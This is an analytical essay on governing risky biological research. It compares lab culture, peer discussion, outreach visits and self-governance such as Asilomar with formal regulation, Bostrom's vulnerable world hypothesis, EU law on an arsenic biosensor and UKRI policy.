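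In pilot work, the trial team found that PIs who opposed formal authorship rules sometimes pressured their staff, knowingly or not, to keep quiet. The team therefore recruited junior members as "peer mentors" to help lead the discussions. Four months later, people in the trained groups were more likely to say they used a formal authorship policy. This is the closest anyone has come to testing a remedy for the virology student's problem, although a dispute about authorship is much less threatening to a PI than a doubt about the whole project.

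Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026), in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, tried a similar approach with 107 members of 19 laboratories at the University of Illinois. Each group, including its PI, spent about 90 minutes discussing how it managed data. The study had no peer mentors. It also lacked random assignment, so the researchers used the earlier trial's control group for comparison. About four months later, participants reported more respectful discussion, fewer disagreements and a better understanding of why data plans matter. The effects were large, at one standard deviation or more.

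Written plans changed much less. Nine of the 12 laboratories that supplied their plans from before and after had altered nothing. Some members told interviewers that practice had improved anyway, and one PI described introducing shared spreadsheets instead of writing a plan. The improvement is plausible, but only nine people gave interviews.

The bigger difficulty is that the participants were volunteers. Plemmons and colleagues had invitations sent to 968 PIs, and 51 showed interest. A PI who volunteers to discuss the group's habits with an outsider is probably not recalcitrant. The study was also about data management, and nobody yet knows whether people would speak as freely about a colleague's careless handling of a pathogen.

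### Judging a concern

If the student does speak up and her concern reaches a committee, the response may depend on who the members are. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* (2025) reports how 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students assessed four real projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. The reviewers' risk ratings varied as much as the students' did. On two projects, the reviewers' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Two reviewers chosen at random agreed on whether to recommend a given safeguard only about 60% of the time.

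Two of the eight experts who assessed a project on insect vectors would have stopped it. If that share held among experts in general, a committee of five would have a (6/8)⁵, or about 24%, chance of including nobody who wanted to stop the project. For a project on psilocybin, a psychedelic drug, one in eight would have stopped it, and the chance rises to (7/8)⁵, or about 51%. Two universities could therefore review the same proposal and hear different objections.

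The study probably overstates how much real committees disagree, because its reviewers worked alone, couldn't question the project teams and assessed borderline cases. The data also date from 2021, and eight opinions give only a rough idea of what experts in general think.

The students rated each project before and after answering questions, based on official guidance, about its possible harms and benefits. On average, their ratings did not change. This suggests that asking people to reflect does not necessarily change their minds, though a questionnaire is much less training than a course, and the students' first judgements may have been sound.

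Biosafety staff also find the rules unclear. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed a two-day workshop held in October 2024. The 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers who attended discussed a new US policy on dual-use research, which the government has since withdrawn. Most supported its aims, but they could not tell what words such as "directly" and "reasonably" covered, and had no guidance on what a risk mitigation plan should contain. One participant was willing to train anyone but didn't know what to teach. Several wanted real cases to help them explain to scientists why the extra work mattered.

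Some participants feared that the policy would be "performative", producing paperwork and public reassurance but no extra safety. One predicted that PIs would "become wordsmiths", learning to describe their projects in ways that avoided review. The participants were invited and the rules had not yet taken effect, so these predictions don't show how common evasion is. They are consistent with earlier research, cited by Gillum and colleagues, which found that high-status PIs often resist safety requirements. A committee that sees only the PI's description may never learn about the student's doubt.

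### Outreach visits and the problem of measurement

Safety staff can learn more by visiting labs. Colorado State University's Biosafety Office oversees research up to BSL-3 on three campuses. Its staff call their inspections "lab outreach visits" and avoid the word "audit", because scientists fear that the office will shut down their research, though this rarely happens. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Moritz, Blair and colleagues, 2023) describes how the approach works.

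Everyone in the office has worked as a life scientist. When its staff ask for a burdensome change, they explain why and invite the researchers to suggest another way to make the work safe. They often discover new risks during visits and informal conversations. Other laboratory members, animal-care staff and greenhouse managers also alert them to projects. Researchers still need approval from the office and the biosafety committee before they start.

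Such a visit would give the virology student a friendly outsider to talk to. It might not settle her doubt, because the office leaves funders to decide which research should happen and does not generally see stopping projects as its role. The visit could still help her PI plan how to publish the results responsibly.

Staff have measured little about the effect of the visits. Incidents are so uncommon that the office rarely learns whether its advice has prevented one. Moritz and colleagues write that it looks for more immediate signs, such as forms that scientists fill in wrongly or a reporting system that isn't working, and treats better relationships as progress. Good relationships probably make people more willing to admit mistakes, but an office could also have them because it never asks for anything difficult. The case study is also not fully independent, because four of its six authors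 work in the office.

The University of Wisconsin–Madison also runs outreach visits, and the evidence for them again comes from staff reports. For *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) drew on eight case studies, including Colorado State's, and interviews with 12 more organisations. They found that even organisations with established practices rarely document them formally, which makes results hard to compare.

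No trial appears to have shown that training or changed norms reduce infections, spills or other incidents in biological laboratories, in large part because such incidents are rare. If a typical laboratory has one recorded infection every 20 years, a trial that followed 34 laboratories for four months would record about 0.6 infections on average, far too few to compare two groups. Near misses are more common, but a better culture should make people report more of them, so a successful programme could appear to have failed.

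These difficulties support Sundaram's concession that research culture is hard to study and change. Measuring particular behaviours, as Greene and colleagues recommend in their review of motivation, could help. For example, researchers could leave a harmless but visible fault in each laboratory, such as an out-of-date inspection label, and count how many groups report it before and after training.

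## What culture and formal rules can each do about catastrophic risk

Sundaram's proposals for universities are part of a wider argument in the 2023 chapter about who should control dangerous science. Many of the first people to worry that science might destroy civilisation wanted a strong central authority. Bertrand Russell argued in 1949 that a scientific society could not be stable without a world government with a monopoly on military force. Sundaram thinks people still propose this kind of solution too quickly.

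### The choice between control and freedom

The usual debate is whether a government should decide in advance which research is safe and direct scientists towards it, or leave scientists alone and trust the market to discourage risky work.

Market pressure can help reduce ordinary hazards. If a company's laboratory keeps having fires, its insurer will raise the premium, and the company may drop its most dangerous work. But premiums do little to address the risk of human extinction, which would leave no insurer to pay and no one to claim. Sundaram thinks insurers may also be unable to pay out after many severe catastrophes short of extinction.

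Sundaram wants to use treaties and national law together with the influence of scientists' teachers, colleagues, employers and funders, who all affect what scientists study and how. She doesn't conclude that central control must be the answer, since having an outside authority restrain science and having it leave science alone both treat science as separate from society.

Sundaram also wants scientists involved because a new technology is easiest to steer early on, before anyone knows much about its effects. This problem is known as the Collingridge dilemma. She wants a varied group of scientists to advise policymakers at every stage, so that governments don't have to guess at the effects or wait until the technology is harder to steer.

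The argument shows that there are many ways to reduce risk, but not how much each one can reduce it. A strict regulator could accept every step and still believe that most of the reduction comes from the law.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explains why much stronger control might be necessary. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom expects that many cities would have been destroyed if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery, and he thinks we avoided this only by luck.

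Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

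In one of Bostrom's examples, a group of five semi-skilled people could spend a year making a biological agent that would kill billions from a single release. Only one such group would have to succeed, and he thinks civilisation would probably last a few years.

He thinks changing people's motives would not help much. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a new weapon would be. It might let one person kill a million people, ten million or everyone, and he treats each factor of ten as roughly equally likely. Killing 15% of the world's population would take about 1,200 attackers at a million deaths each, but only one with the worst weapon. Halving the number of attackers lowers that number by about 0.3 factors of ten (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30). If the number needed could lie anywhere in a range of three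 factors of ten, halving would change the outcome in about 0.3/3, or 10%, of cases. With a range of six, it would be 5%.

Bostrom concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software looks for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. It would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread online within days, so governments might have to start building it before they knew of a specific threat.

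He regards the hypothesis itself as an open question. He warns that surveillance could be used to protect despots and punish unpopular opinions, and that if extremists captured a world government, nobody might ever be able to replace it. Even an unused surveillance system would be a form of "turnkey totalitarianism". He leaves open whether such measures would be desirable overall, and suggests starting with more modest ones, such as background checks in some laboratories, better whistleblower systems and a few closely monitored suppliers of synthetic DNA.

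Sundaram acknowledges that Bostrom is not simply recommending surveillance, but she argues that any "one-shot solution" is unlikely to be effective or practicable in the long term. She thinks science is too varied, and scientists face too many conflicting incentives, for a single top-down system, and she would prefer something closer to a federation. She also warns that totalitarian governments have long used surveillance in the name of protection, and that fear of catastrophe may make people more willing to accept it.

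These are good reasons not to rely on surveillance, but they don't refute Bostrom's conditional claim that if mass killing became very easy, weaker measures would fail, whether or not stronger ones were practical. Sundaram and Bostrom are closer on present policy than they first appear, since most of his modest measures would fit into her layered system. Their disagreement matters most if a technology gives ordinary people the power to cause a catastrophe.

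### Asilomar as a test of self-governance

Molecular biologists faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1970s. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that some feared might cause cancer in people, into the common bacterium *E. coli*. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, telephoned to ask why. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but Pollack's question led him to talk it over with colleagues, and he abandoned the experiment a few months later, before there were any rules against it (Cobb 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

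Other scientists soon showed that bacteria could copy recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different sources. Although the technique had not harmed anyone, in 1974 Berg and others publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until they could hold a conference. Sundaram writes that, as far as anyone can know, scientists kept to the moratorium.

The conference took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Its organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended matching containment to the estimated risk and described four levels. The lowest level banned eating and smoking in the laboratory, and the next also banned sucking liquids into a pipette by mouth. Moderate-risk work required gloves and negative air pressure, while high-risk work required air locks and showers. Scientists would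 also use weakened bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. The statement recommended that researchers defer experiments that were too dangerous even with these precautions, including cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms.

Berg and colleagues also paid attention to culture. They made principal investigators responsible for telling staff about the hazards before an experiment began, called for free and open discussion, and considered training essential to every containment measure.

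The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then turned the recommendations into guidelines. According to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), institutions that receive NIH money must follow the guidelines, and private companies have done so voluntarily. The paper calls the result a remarkable success. The original fears now look greatly overstated, and the NIH has relaxed some of the rules as scientists have learned more.

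Asilomar is weaker evidence for self-governance than its reputation suggests. The purely voluntary phase was short, and the field was small and new. Once that phase ended, institutions had a financial reason to comply. Because the feared hazards mostly did not appear, nobody knows how well the arrangement would have handled a real one.

The organisers also left biological warfare off the agenda. At the time, people thought the Biological Weapons Convention had largely dealt with it, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The treaty came into force a month after the conference, but it has no verification provisions, and evidence later emerged that states and others had defied it. The participants included about 150 molecular biologists and one bioethicist. Cobb thinks Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist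 who campaigned against biological weapons, would have helped them understand the threat, but he was not there.

Sundaram asks whether the scientists were trying to forestall stricter regulation. *Pathogen Security* (2015) counts it as an achievement that scientists avoided restrictive legislation by being proactive. The historian Susan Wright is more critical. In an email quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, she writes that the conference was designed to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical questions. Wright belongs to Biosafety Now, a campaign group, and other historians may read the organisers' motives differently.

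A wish to avoid legislation may affect which risks a profession is willing to discuss, though it doesn't make the containment rules any worse. Better containment lets research continue, whereas discussing weapons might lead to the conclusion that some research should stop. Self-governance is therefore likely to do better on accidents than on misuse. Scientists did discuss weapons at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025, and one of the 27 "entreaties" from the meeting condemns them. But an entreaty needed endorsements from only 10% of those attending, so the collection is far from a new consensus.

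Sundaram finds a broader kind of self-governance among AI researchers. A 2017 conference, also at Asilomar, produced 23 principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues. In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a major AI conference, began requiring authors to describe the ethical aspects and possible social consequences of their work. Researchers also wrote open letters, founded safety centres and advised governments. She sees these as signs that a community can develop many ways to govern itself, but acknowledges that lists of principles may not be enough. Since January 2026, large AI developers have also had legal duties under a California law, SB 53, which requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days.

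### The arsenic biosensor and European law

Formal rules also influence which technologies scientists develop. European law divides work with genetically modified organisms into two categories. "Contained use" takes place behind barriers that limit contact with people and the environment, normally in a laboratory or factory. "Deliberate release" means intentionally introducing an organism into the environment without specific containment measures, as when a farmer plants a modified crop. Lawmakers wrote this division into two directives in 1990, when few products fell between the two categories.

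The arsenic biosensor contained *Bacillus subtilis*, a harmless bacterium used in fermented foods, with extra mutations to stop it from surviving outside. The bacteria sat on filter paper with pores too small for them to pass through, under a welded plastic blister, in a hard case that sealed itself once someone had added well water. Sundaram and colleagues call this "contained release", in which the bacteria would leave the laboratory but were meant to stay inside the case.

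The team wanted British approval before or alongside use in Nepal, partly because researchers from rich countries have a history of testing unregulated technology on poorer ones. Nepal had no suitable approval process of its own. At meetings with the two responsible British regulators, participants thought it inappropriate to treat the device as a deliberate release. They turned to an exemption in the contained-use law for microorganisms that the European Commission lists as safe enough to escape the usual requirements, but the list was empty.

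In 2013 a British scientific committee examined the team's application and was satisfied with the containment. The Health and Safety Executive sent it to the Commission. After eight months of trying to contact the Commission, the team learned that it had to apply again, using guidance for a directive that was no longer in force. The Commission then passed the application to the European Food Safety Authority because that body had a standing committee on genetic modification, even though the bacteria were not meant to be eaten. Six months later, the committee asked for more information. Nobody could tell the team whether a good answer would lead to approval, or who had the power to grant it. The grant ran out and the researchers dispersed.

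A German team had more success with a different arsenic biosensor. It equipped a van as a mobile laboratory, which regulators in Saxony accepted as contained use. But the tests needed the van and trained scientists, so villagers couldn't buy a kit and use it themselves. A British company that dyes textiles with bacteria also obtained licences, because its work takes place in identifiable premises. Its first licence in Portugal took more than eight months, and the next two took about a month each.

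Sundaram and colleagues worry that researchers will learn to choose whichever design is easiest to license, even if another is safer or more useful. Work on the British biosensor moved towards a version without living cells. Sundaram and colleagues recommend a single point of entry for applications, a range of containment categories and a regulator with clear authority to decide.

This account of bureaucratic delay comes from people affected by it, and the device posed no catastrophic risk. The case still shows how a team can build in several layers of safety and get little credit for them under the rules. It is also a warning for anyone who favours many levers, because several public bodies were involved in the decision and none took responsibility for it.

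### What British policy asks of scientists

In March 2022, Hobson, Sundaram and colleagues made coordination the main theme of their *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry on The Biological Security Strategy*. They recommended a national body to bring together government, scientists, industry and civil society. This body would develop ways to assess the security risks of research from start to finish, expand biosecurity education and run regular horizon scans, in which experts look for developments that may soon matter. They warned that a "static rulebook" would quickly become redundant.

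They also wanted the body to collect evidence on laboratory safety and on how to change behaviour. This was sensible because, as they admitted, no large, systematic survey supported the common view that scientists know too little about misuse. They did not present education as a cheap alternative to regulation, and said that training the many thousands of life scientists in Britain would require long-term resources far beyond anything then planned.

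UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public umbrella body for seven research councils, now asks for some of the same things. Its *Policy statement on biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, last updated on 2 June 2026, covers all UKRI-funded work. Its principles include "a proportionate, risk-aware research and innovation culture" and self-governance, alongside compliance with the law.

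Applicants must weigh risks against benefits when they first conceive a project, and consider safer methods before riskier ones. For example, a virologist might use a pseudovirus to study how a dangerous virus enters cells. Researchers must report any significant increase in risk to UKRI. Their institutions should provide a way to raise concerns about other people's work, so that the doctoral student who doubted her supervisor's experiment would at least be able to report her doubts.

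UKRI says that declaring a risk will not count against an application, which gives applicants one less reason to hide it. It can also delay funding until a safety committee has reviewed the project, or attach special conditions to a grant. A funder can thus use its money to support a norm, much as the NIH did after Asilomar. How well this works will depend on enforcement, and the policy does not cover privately funded groups, although the law still does.

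### An accident, a careless group and a malicious actor

When a conscientious researcher tears her glove while handling a modified virus, rules requiring suitable containment and training have already reduced the danger, but at first only she knows about the tear. If the virus can spread between people, a day's silence could allow an outbreak to start, and the surveys described earlier found that many researchers have left an accident unreported. Culture probably contributes most in a case like this, because she doesn't want to cause harm and only needs to feel able to report the tear. The same applies if her virus becomes more dangerous during an experiment that a committee approved without expecting this.

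A careless group is harder to change. Its members may be comfortable with each other and agree that the safety office fusses too much, so more trust within the group would not help. Useful pressure comes from outside, through inspectors, licences, a funder who can follow up on risk management, and colleagues elsewhere in the building who are willing to complain. Professional norms still matter because inspectors visit only occasionally and often depend on tip-offs, but without penalties the group can ignore its critics.

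A malicious actor doesn't care about norms or guidance, but formal controls can make his work harder. British law regulates which sites may hold certain pathogens and toxins, and the government has issued screening guidance for suppliers of synthetic DNA. Culture can help indirectly, if a colleague notices an odd order or a supplier's employee asks about it, but it does very little against someone who works alone and already has what he needs.

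Critics of self-governance can therefore argue that it fails where the stakes are highest. The responsible conduct of a thousand scientists doesn't undo the harm done by one who releases a pandemic pathogen. Rice University gives a milder example from computational biology. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left the sequences of viruses known to infect people out of its training data. Within a month of publication, a user had added those sequences back and posted the altered model online.

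Sundaram's layered view is a partial reply, because no layer has to stop everyone if each makes success less likely. How much this helps depends on how many people are capable of an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each capable person has a one in 100,000 chance of attempting one. With 1,000 capable people, the overall chance of at least one attempt is about 1%. If screening and watchful colleagues halve each person's chance, the overall chance falls to about 0.5%. With a million capable people, the overall chance is over 99.9%, and the same halving still leaves it above 99%.

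Norms, vetting and restrictions are most valuable while dangerous skills are rare, and one of their most useful effects is to keep those skills rare. Bostrom accepts that closer screening of laboratory staff could delay the danger by several years if a new technology at first required specialists. Scientists can also delay it by choosing safer experiments and taking care over what they publish, though a single colleague who publishes anyway can undo much of this. If the ability did spread to millions of people, the layered view would offer no good solution short of the surveillance that Sundaram wants to avoid.

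Governments can be malicious actors too. A government running a weapons programme can recruit willing scientists, keep them away from colleagues who might object, and exempt the programme from its own rules. Sundaram asks what room there is for distributed governance when a state demands a particular technology, but she doesn't identify a measure that would work in that case.
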